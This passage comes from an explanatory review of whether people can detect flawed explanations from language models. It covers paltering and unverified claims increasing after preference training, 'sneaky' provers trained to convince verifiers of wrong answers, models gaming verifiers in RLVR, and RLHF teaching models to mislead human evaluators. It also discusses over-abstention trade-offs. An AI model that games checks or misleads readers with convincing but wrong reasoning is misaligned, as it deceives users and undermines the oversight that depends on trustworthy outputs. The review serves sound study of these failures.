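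| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without support | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

Paltering is the hardest of these for a reader to catch, because an assistant that praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk has said nothing false, incoherent or implausible. After training, paltering also did the most damage to customers' choices. The researchers estimated that it lowered their measure of customer benefit by 0.89, up from 0.49 before training.

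The shop was close to a worst case because the customer could check almost nothing and the model was rewarded for pleasing them immediately. The increases elsewhere were much smaller. The category counts also depend on another language model's judgment, and human raters agreed only slightly about what belonged in each category. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Preference training could produce both results by removing errors that raters recognize and encouraging errors they like. In a separate experiment, preference training made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers.

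### Rewarding models for abstaining

Several groups have penalized wrong answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that reward right answers, penalize wrong ones and give nothing for abstaining. TruthRL makes the penalty as large as the reward, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The paper's own method gives finer control over the confidence target and, in its tests, largely preserved the model's general capabilities.

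A model can also learn to abstain too often, since "I don't know" is always safe. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong, but shrinks that reward if the model abstains too often across a batch of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Rewarding abstention can therefore reduce false answers, but developers still have to decide how many right answers they will give up in exchange.

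### Training models to challenge the question

Abstaining when unsure does little to stop a model from answering nonsense questions if it is no less confident in its answers to them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. Across five models, confidence in the answer was almost useless for telling the two halves apart, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.58. Du and Hu found a much stronger signal, but they found it in models' internal activity, on problems that broke formal rules.

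Models differ widely in how often they make up answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises to a language model that runs on users' devices. The model made up answers to 69.1% of them, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable small model. If text prediction alone determined how often models make up answers, models of similar size should do so at similar rates. The comparison suggests that the behavior is not fixed, though it can't show which part of training made the difference.

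Direct attempts to teach models to reject false premises have had mixed results. According to *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), earlier studies found that even models trained to identify and refute false premises struggled to do so. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) compared several methods on four benchmarks and found that models that got better at rejecting false premises consistently got worse at answering sound questions. The main cause was the fact-checking step, which often rejected premises just because it couldn't verify them.

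Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common false premises are. If a quarter of questions have one and a method gains 20 points on those, it breaks even when it loses 6.7 points on the others. If one question in 20 has a false premise, a loss of slightly over 1 point on the others cancels the same gain. The methods in that comparison lowered overall accuracy at realistic proportions of false-premise questions.

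The lesson may also fail to carry over to other kinds of bad question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model that reads images on 12,000 examples, half of them "negative" examples meant to teach it to reject false premises about valid images. After this training, its failure rate on valid questions about invalid images, which it should have declined, rose from 44.7% to 73.9%. Training aimed at invalid images brought the rate down to 6.1%, so the model could learn to decline these questions but needed the right kind of examples. This was a single training run on one model.

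### Explaining to a weaker checker

Prover-verifier training aims to improve the explanation itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding only the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

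The researchers then set a strong model, the prover, to convince a verifier that had used about a thousandth of its pre-training compute. The training alternated between two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing wrong ones.

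The verifier's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again, and the sneaky prover had to find another. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects wrong ones from any prover of the same kind (soundness).

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave five times nine as 36. A later one repeated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya but multiplied Aliya's age by five, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. Its arithmetic was correct, but the calculation of Shawna's age did not match the sentence before it.

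Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and left out four whose judgments were no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and they were right far more often. The method kept about half of the accuracy gain from rewarding right answers alone, and they call the lost half a legibility tax.

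They suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and a "translator" that rewrote its solutions for a verifier got 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

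The translator must keep the solver's answer, so its text is a post-hoc explanation by design. Kim and Lee acknowledge that when the solver is wrong, even the faithful translator is in effect trying to trick the verifier. The reader's protection then depends entirely on how good the verifier is.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, applies the idea to mathematical proofs. A trained verifier looks for faults in each proof, and the model that writes the proofs is rewarded for their quality and for finding and fixing its own mistakes. A second check greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier made up. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics, which shows that rewarding the argument can work on problems much harder than grade-school ones.

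### Satisfying the checker

Critics of these methods worry that a model rewarded for passing a check will learn to pass it whether or not its reasons are sound. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a model has to produce six pairs of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. The prompt includes a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar failure in reasoning tasks, where models met the verifier's criteria without doing the reasoning it was supposed to test.

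*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess an answer and then verify it, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was guessed or derived. It suggests penalizing flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers, though this adds another check that a model might learn to satisfy.

Kirchner and colleagues' own experiments give the critics some support. With a verifier ten times smaller than usual, the prover filled the solution to the Shawna problem with repeated offers to define "useful concepts", turned the ages into dollars and answered 385. In another experiment, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round they trained it until it scored well while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right. Retraining the verifier on these solutions made it harder to fool,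 but a small pilot study with design flaws found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the prover's work.

They reply that prover-verifier training is designed on the assumption that the prover will cheat. In its sneaky role, the prover searches for the verifier's weaknesses, and the verifier then trains on each trick that works. Over several rounds, separately trained attackers also needed more and more steps to fool the verifier. This is decent evidence within grade-school math, although Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks were far from complete.

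The reply also depends on having known correct answers. Without them, nobody can label the sneaky solutions as wrong, and Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. For example, there is no answer key for advice on whether to change jobs. A developer could still reward explanations that people find convincing, but that would resemble the experiment in which the prover learned to convince the verifier of wrong answers.

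## Two views of what a reader can catch from the text alone

Rewarding a model for convincing explanations would do little harm if only sound explanations convinced people. Psychologists, who began studying the question long before chatbots existed, disagree about how well people check what they hear and read. Some argue that people routinely test what others tell them against what they already know, so giving reasons for a false claim makes it easier to reject. Others argue that people read for the gist and take ease of reading as a sign that nothing is wrong.

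### Readers as checkers

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, make the fullest case for the first view. They claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners, while listeners normally gain only if what they hear is true and relevant. If listeners had no way to adjust their trust, listening would often do them more harm than good. Yet people everywhere depend on what others tell them, so they must be adjusting their trust well enough to benefit on average.

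Vigilance in this sense goes together with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks distracted or aggressive.

People can direct this vigilance at the speaker, by asking whether the person is competent and honest, or at what the speaker claims. Checking the claim is largely a by-product of understanding it. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. As you make sense of this, you recall that doctors train for many years. Now you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that Gil is a doctor, and you noticed the problem without looking for it. The check takes little effort, but Sperber and colleagues admit that it is imperfect, because it uses only the few beliefs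 that come to mind during comprehension.

A speaker who expects this resistance can offer reasons. In one of their examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, and replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can now ask whether the visits took place and whether they support her conclusion. If she had only asserted that Steve has a girlfriend, Andy could only have decided whether to take her word for it. On this theory, reasoning exists mainly to help speakers convince others and to help listeners be convinced only when they should be. Mercier, a coauthor, later suggested that people explicitly evaluate coherence to assess what others tell them, and that they examine their own beliefs this way to avoid looking incoherent.

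Sperber and colleagues point out that speakers can exploit this defense, because a listener who relies on coherence accepts a claim more readily once it fits with other things the listener believes. If Barbara had invented the trips to New York and Andy could not check, he would have found her reason just as convincing.

Some experiments seem to show that people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is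 a good father", and did not find that people accepted them automatically.

### Readers who settle for the gist

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. In the first experiments on this "Moses illusion", published in 1981, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the expected answer to the four distorted questions 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the relevant facts. The illusion depended on similarity of meaning and vanished when Nixon replaced Moses.

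People who answer a question containing a wrong name might notice the mistake and politely answer the question they were meant to hear. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) reviews experiments in which Reder and colleagues tested this by telling some participants to ignore wrong names and others to watch for them. If people noticed the errors anyway, ignoring them would take an extra step, but the participants told to ignore them were faster and more accurate. Reder and colleagues concluded that readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly and accept it if enough of it matches.

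Speckmann and Unkelbach tried to rule out other explanations in four experiments with 914 people. Every question came with an option to mark it as unanswerable, but students in the first experiment still gave the expected answer to 49% of the distorted ones. In the second experiment, which was online, the figure was 52%, even counting only the questions for which the participant could supply the correct name or term. The third experiment paid for correct answers and deducted the same amount for wrong ones. Participants fell for 48% of the distorted questions with no money at stake, 45% with 15 cents per question, and 40% with 30 cents. A possible bonus of €12 therefore reduced the rate by only about 8 percentage points, which counts against the view that people miss such errors because they don't care.

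Readers can also miss a contradiction between two neighboring words. In a 1993 experiment listed in Büttner's table of earlier studies, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury "the surviving dead", and only 23% noticed the problem. In another experiment, they asked about burying survivors and varied the accident. Between 26% and 46% noticed the error for a plane crash, depending on the wording, and between 73% and 93% for a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question sounded normal.

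This evidence has a weakness as a guide to explanations, because a question about Moses presupposes that he was on the Ark and asks about something else. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements and asked whether they were true, the error rate fell to 26.5%. Büttner also found more errors with questions than with statements. In two 1987 experiments by Baker and Wagner, people caught 89% and 80% of false claims in the main clause of a sentence, but 81% and 69% of those in a subordinate clause, such as the claim that doctors once let blood with the aid of rats. People seem to check what a sentence asserts more carefully than what it mentions in passing, as we would expect if they were vigilant but had limited attention.

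Knowing a subject well also helps people catch such errors. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) examined whether people still miss them in their own field. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion.

### Does easy reading lower a reader's guard?

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, argue that when text is easy to read, people treat it as familiar, and that they treat familiar text as true. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the color of the print made it easy to read, and more likely to accept a saying when it rhymed.

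In a test of whether ease of reading also hides errors, 32 students read the Moses question in either plain black Arial or a gray script font. With the plain font, 15 of 17 students (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) with the script font. But on an ordinary question, the script font also lowered the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, from 88% to 53%. The script font seems to have made students doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong, rather than helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A second experiment, which asked 60 students about Joshua and the whale, found a similar pattern, though the drop on the ordinary question was not statistically significant.

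*Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Again, fewer people answered "two" in the script font (69%) than in the plain font (92%, p = 0.04). Both studies are small and rest on a single trick question. The broader claim that hard-to-read print makes people reason better has held up less well in replication. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that result, as part of a large project called Many Labs 2. The original effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and the replication found −0.03.

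Song and Schwarz changed only how the letters looked, so their experiments alone can't establish that fluent wording has the same effect. If it does, a model's fluent explanation has an advantage that has nothing to do with its reasons.

### Missing a contradiction and feeling sure

An explanation requires more of a reader than a trivia question does, because the reader has to keep several statements in mind together. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested this with 94 psychology students. Each student read three short texts, on the Black Death, inflation and political media. Two of the texts ended with adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. In the text on media, one sentence reported frequent swings in voters' preferences, and the next gave a reason for "this stability".

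The conditions favored detection. Glenberg and colleagues told the students to search for contradictions, went through a practice text with them and let them read at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

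They varied two things. Some students read only the final paragraph of each text, and others read two introductory paragraphs first. The last sentence either presented the contradictory point as something already established ("this stability") or introduced it as new information. Each of the four combinations had 47 readings:

| Length of text | How the last sentence presented the point | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and felt they understood |
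|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already established | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | As new | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | As already established | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

Students found most of the contradictions, 122 of 188 (65%), but they had been told to look for them. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and in 68% of those where they missed it.

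Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of wording by how readers connect sentences. A phrase such as "this stability" makes the reader look back for what it refers to, and in doing so notice the conflict. Information presented as new requires no search, so the reader adds it without looking back. They propose that readers feel confident because they assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. Fluent text contains few such signals.

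The wording that hid contradictions best is also typical of explanations. In the "new" version of the media text, the last sentence said that confusion may keep citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". This small argument makes sense by itself, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing its conclusion with the previous sentence. Many statements in a chatbot's explanation have this form, since each step is supposed to lead to something new.

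Three texts are weak evidence for a general rule, however. Glenberg and colleagues suspect that longer introductions might help readers who expect an essay exam, because those readers would read for the overall structure. Searching for faults also led the students to report contradictions that weren't there, in 17% of sound one-paragraph texts and 30% of sound three-paragraph ones. *Realizing That You Don't Understand* found a similar weakness in elementary school children. Even 12-year-olds judged many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions to be comprehensible, although they remembered the contents well and could draw the inferences.

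### Profound-sounding nonsense

A text can also impress readers without meaning anything. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) showed participants buzzwords arranged at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", and asked them to rate the profundity of each sentence on a five-point scale. Some participants found real depth in them. Grammar seems essential to the effect, since "Unparalleled transforms meaning hidden abstract" is obviously nonsense. People who tended to think analytically gave lower ratings.

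Many researchers have since used the scale. PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* describes a meta-analysis of 46 experiments with more than 13,600 participants. There are few direct replications. FORRT's *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* lists one, from 2019, with a mixed outcome. The replication linked high ratings to a tendency to see patterns where there are none, but was less conclusive about whether people with this tendency were worse at telling nonsense from sense or just gave higher ratings in general.

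That distinction matters because some participants in the original research also found mundane statements profound. Calling a sentence profound is different from believing it, and a charitable reader might treat it as poetry. PsyPost's *People who are religious and ontologically confused are more likely to share* (2018) quotes a researcher who says the scale relies heavily on spiritual, New Age language. In that study, people were less willing to share the statements than to call them profound. These experiments show that good grammar and impressive words can make meaningless statements seem meaningful, but they provide little evidence of how a reader would treat a nonsensical reason for a practical claim, such as that a car needs a new part.

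### Why the usual checks work badly on chatbots

Both views developed from research on text written by people. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus considers what happens to five of a reader's ordinary methods when the text comes from a chatbot.

The first is authority, or believing a source because it has earned a reputation. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of discourse but no model of the world. The claim that it has no model of the world is the weakest step in the argument, because Du and Hu found that models register when a problem is impossible. But the same models answered anyway, so an internal representation of the facts doesn't give a user much reason to defer to what a model writes. A published accuracy rate wouldn't be enough reason either, because accuracy varies with the chatbot's version, the topic and the wording of the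 question.

The second method is to judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so an expert style is decent evidence of expertise in a human author. A chatbot can write in an expert style on any subject, including ones it gets wrong. If readers take fluency as a sign of soundness, as the second view holds, they are relying on a cue that was useful with human authors but is now largely unreliable.

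Judging the content works better, but it only helps a reader reject an answer. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known label in the philosophy of science, and got the answer that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows nothing about the thesis can reject this, because two of the three names don't match. But if all three had matched, that would have been no reason to believe the rest of the answer. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, the assertion is some evidence for it. Magnus denies that a chatbot's output provides this evidence, because a chatbot does not distinguish asserting from guessing.

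The fourth method, calibration, means testing a source on what you already know before trusting it on what you don't. This works with human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. But ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and flatly wrong ones about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. A philosopher who had checked the answers about inductive risk would have been misled into trusting the ones about the thesis more.

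The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that anyone willing to consult traditional sources has little need for the chatbot. His first claim seems too pessimistic. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 did better when it answered twice, which suggests that disagreement between answers is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat a mistake.

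Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, and accepts that readers could combine these methods or find others. The examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a newer model might well get the thesis right. But when a newer model did get something wrong, its expert style would still not be a sign of expert knowledge.

### What a perfect reader could catch

A reader who never got tired and made no mistakes in logic, but knew only what words and numbers mean, could still check whether all the statements in an explanation could be true together. If they can't, the explanation fails whatever the facts are, as ChatGPT's answer about Brazil did.

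If the situation a text describes is possible, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is the actual one. Suppose that everything in the text is true in one possible world and that something in it is false in another. The reader has only the text, which is the same in both worlds, so a verdict of "true" or "false" must also be the same in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. More careful reading can't help, because the difference between the worlds is not in the text. The exceptions are statements that are true in every possible world, such as those of mathematics. A complete proof contains everything a perfect reader needs to confirm it.

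Suppose an explanation reports that 90 of 120 patients in a trial recovered, or 75%. If it gave the figures as 90 of 120 and 85%, a reader could see that they don't match. But 102 of 120 and 85% is as coherent as the original. With 120 patients, there are 121 coherent versions of the sentence, from no recoveries to 120, and at most one is true. Checking the arithmetic rules out every mismatched version, but it can't rule out any of these 121.

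Readers can rule out more versions using what they already know. A doctor who knows that the treatment cannot have cured more than half the patients would reject the 60 versions with more than 60 recoveries, leaving 61.

Detail and coherence are good evidence that a story is true when the details come from separate sources. If two witnesses who have never spoken give the same license plate, the best explanation is usually that both saw it. The coherence of a chatbot's explanation is not good evidence in this way, because the model wrote each sentence to follow from those before it. For example, GPT-4's false factors for 10,733 agreed with its "No" only because the "No" had prompted them.

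Even an incoherent explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The contradiction may be in a side remark, or the reasons may fail to support a conclusion that happens to be true. Real readers also fall far short of catching every contradiction. An explanation with 30 statements contains 435 pairs that could conflict and 4,060 sets of three. Some contradictions appear only when three statements are compared. In the Brazil example, any two of the three statements (the two population figures and the claim of "more than two thirds") are compatible, but all three together are not. Nobody checks every combination, so what people catch depends on which statements they happen to compare.

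### What each view predicts

A reader without outside knowledge has no way to reject a coherent falsehood. On both views, then, a coherent explanation for a wrong answer should make readers more likely to accept that answer, whether they are vigilant or careless. The views differ only about explanations with faults that readers could find, and Kim and colleagues included some of these in their experiment with ChatGPT.

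| Situation | If readers check for coherence | If readers settle for the gist |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer's explanation contradicts itself | They accept the answer much less often than with a coherent explanation | They accept it nearly as often |
| The contradiction requires comparing distant sentences or doing a calculation | Many miss it, but fewer when the answer matters to them | Most miss it, even when the answer matters to them |
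| The explanation conflicts with something they know | They usually notice | They notice only if the conflict is glaring |
| They miss the fault | Some are left with doubts | They feel that they understood |

The views also differ on the overall effect of explanations. Suppose readers accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when a chatbot gives no reasons. If readers are good at checking and many bad explanations have visible faults, adding explanations might raise acceptance of right answers to 80% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 30%. If readers respond mainly to fluency, both figures should rise by about the same amount, say to 80% and 60%. Readers would then trust the chatbot more without being any better at telling when it was wrong.

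## Whether bad explanations are becoming rarer or only harder to see

Newer language models make fewer obvious mistakes than older ones. This could be because bad explanations are becoming rarer, because the remaining ones are harder to notice, or both. The rate at which readers are misled is the model's error rate multiplied by the fraction of its errors they accept. If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and readers accept 40% of those, they come away with 8 false beliefs. A newer model that gets only 10 wrong also leaves them with 8 if they accept 80% of its errors.

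### What readers found in early models

Dou and colleagues made an early count of errors using Scarecrow, the error scheme for news prose. They collected about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, in which workers marked more than 41,000 passages. Journalists wrote some of the paragraphs, and the rest came from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), a model of the same size trained on news, and GPT-3 (175 billion).

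Larger models wrote less text that was incoherent, defied common sense or got well-known facts wrong. Bad math was no less common in GPT-3 than in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, though models have since become far better at mathematics. Self-contradiction was more common in the larger models than in GPT-2 Small, and dropped again only in the journalists' prose. GPT-2 Small was so often incoherent that few of its statements had a clear enough meaning to contradict each other. As models became more coherent, readers therefore encountered more self-contradictions, which take more work to find.

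The counts also depended on how the software picked each token. When GPT-3 always picked the most probable token, workers marked more errors than in GPT-2 XL's text. When the researchers added a penalty for tokens GPT-3 had already used often, workers marked about as few errors as in the journalists' prose.

That last result does not mean that GPT-3 wrote as accurately as a journalist, because the totals include only the errors that workers noticed. The totals would fall if models made fewer errors, but also if the errors became harder to see. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer would notice fewer errors than these workers, who had scored at least 90 out of 100 on a paid training course and typically spent three and a half minutes on a single short paragraph.

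### Asking about things that don't exist

Nonsense questions avoid this problem. They have no correct explanation, so a grader only has to check whether the model objected instead of looking for a hidden error. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a collection of such questions. Its first version had 55. The second has 100, in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and uses 13 techniques to make nonsense look legitimate.

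Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, describes how the grading works. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each give every answer one of three grades:

- Green means clear pushback. The model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to go along with it.
- Amber means that the model flags some problems but still works with the premise.
- Red means that it answers confidently, as if the question were valid.

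One of the legal questions concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of passages in a board resolution. Directors have fiduciary duties, such as loyalty to the company, but lawyers have no scale for how intensely a paragraph imposes them. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark's methods, quotes the answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model wrote that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it", defined it as the degree to which a passage requires good faith, prudence and loyalty, and built a scoring framework on that definition. All three judges graded the answer red.

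Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Arena's figures for clear pushback show what happened next:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
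| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Arena comments that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much. That seems harsh, since one rate quadrupled and the other more than doubled, though Google's rate did fall from the 48% that Gemini 3 Pro had reached. Scores for other developers' models were 78% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 13% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2% for Mistral Large. By September 2026 the best score on the project's own results page was about 95%, and the gaps between developers were still wide.

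Size explains only part of these gaps, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion. Arena concludes that developers can train models to spot nonsense, which fits the view that bad explanations come from training, though not necessarily from its rewards. Training a model on another model's answers doesn't seem to be enough to teach it this skill. Orbis found that models from three developers that Anthropic accuses of training on Claude's output averaged 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 2, about the same as unrelated models (0.656) and far below Claude models (1.352).

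### Can the scores be trusted?

The judges come from three of the companies whose models they grade, so they could favor their own company's models. Orbis reanalyzed 8,000 graded answers to check for this. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's models 0.261 points more than the other two judges did on average, which is consistent with a bias toward its own family. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Anthropic's models 0.045 points less than the others did, so favoritism by its own judge does not explain Claude's lead. Orbis notes in *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made the analysis feasible in an afternoon, so the check for favoritism also relied on a tool from one of the graded companies.

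The judges might still all favor a certain kind of answer. Their instructions tell them to give a red grade to an answer that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then works with it. Claude's answers averaged 1,488 characters, while those of unrelated models averaged 3,856, and a refusal is easier to notice when there is less helpful detail around it. Orbis argues that the benchmark therefore confuses noticing nonsense with refusing it in a particular style. Of 3,242 red answers, 194 (6%) explicitly said that something was wrong with the question. But regrading those as amber would raise no listed developer's average by more than 0.06, which is small compared with the 0.58 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

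The style of an answer also matters to someone who relies on it. A user who receives a scoring framework for fiduciary intensity may well use it, even if the answer opens with a caveat that the term is not standard.

The questions and graded answers are also public, so a developer could train on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. This becomes more likely with time, so it casts more doubt on the 95% from September 2026 than on the first jump in late 2025.

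Another weakness of BullshitBench is that all its questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would score 100% and be useless. In other tests, training models to reject false premises has made them worse at answering sound questions, so a benchmark that reports pushback rates should also report how often models object to sound questions. With these reservations, BullshitBench is good evidence that some developers' models now explain nonexistent things much less often, though it provides little evidence about whether their explanations of real things have improved.

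### Does more reasoning help?

Arena found that longer reasoning did not reliably raise the rate of clear pushback on bad questions and lowered it in several model families, even though a model that thinks before answering has more opportunity to notice a bad question. Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings for the same model and found that reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6.

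Without extended reasoning, for example, Gemini 3 Pro opened its answer to one legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got a green grade. With reasoning, it called the same question magnificent and built an answer from cognitive fluency theory, signaling theory and the psychology of litigation. All three judges graded that answer red. Orbis suspects that reasoning lowers scores partly by making answers longer, but the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.379, so length would account for about 14% of the variation.

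In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning on a much larger scale, giving 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and others leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made math problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

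The researchers then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had trained them. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and they declined less often even in math and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. They often invented the missing information and calculated an answer from it. When the researchers allowed one of them, s1.1, up to eight times as many reasoning tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems but declined the unanswerable ones no more often, and on one dataset less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

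The reasoning traces contained more doubt than the final answers. A trace could include a remark that the problem was missing a number, and the model would still give a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it. Du and Hu found much the same with problems that break formal rules.

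Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked the open model family Tülu 3 through its stages of training. Imitating good answers and then preference training tended to make the model better at declining to answer, except when a question left out details. The last stage, which rewarded correct final answers that software could check, made the model worse at this. A written instruction to decline certain kinds of questions made both reasoning and ordinary models decline more often, so the failure comes partly from how the models interpret their task.

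The models tested in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. A small Llama model classified whether each answer counted as declining, and it was right on about 88% of a sample. In Orbis's newer comparison, reasoning slightly improved the scores of Claude models. AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but it does show that better problem-solving doesn't automatically make this kind of bad explanation rarer.

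### Wrong answers that became more convincing

None of these benchmarks measures whether people notice the remaining faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers a model gave before and after preference training.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, all native English speakers, had the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before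 or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward based on people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other used a general reward based on votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly try a few simple tests.

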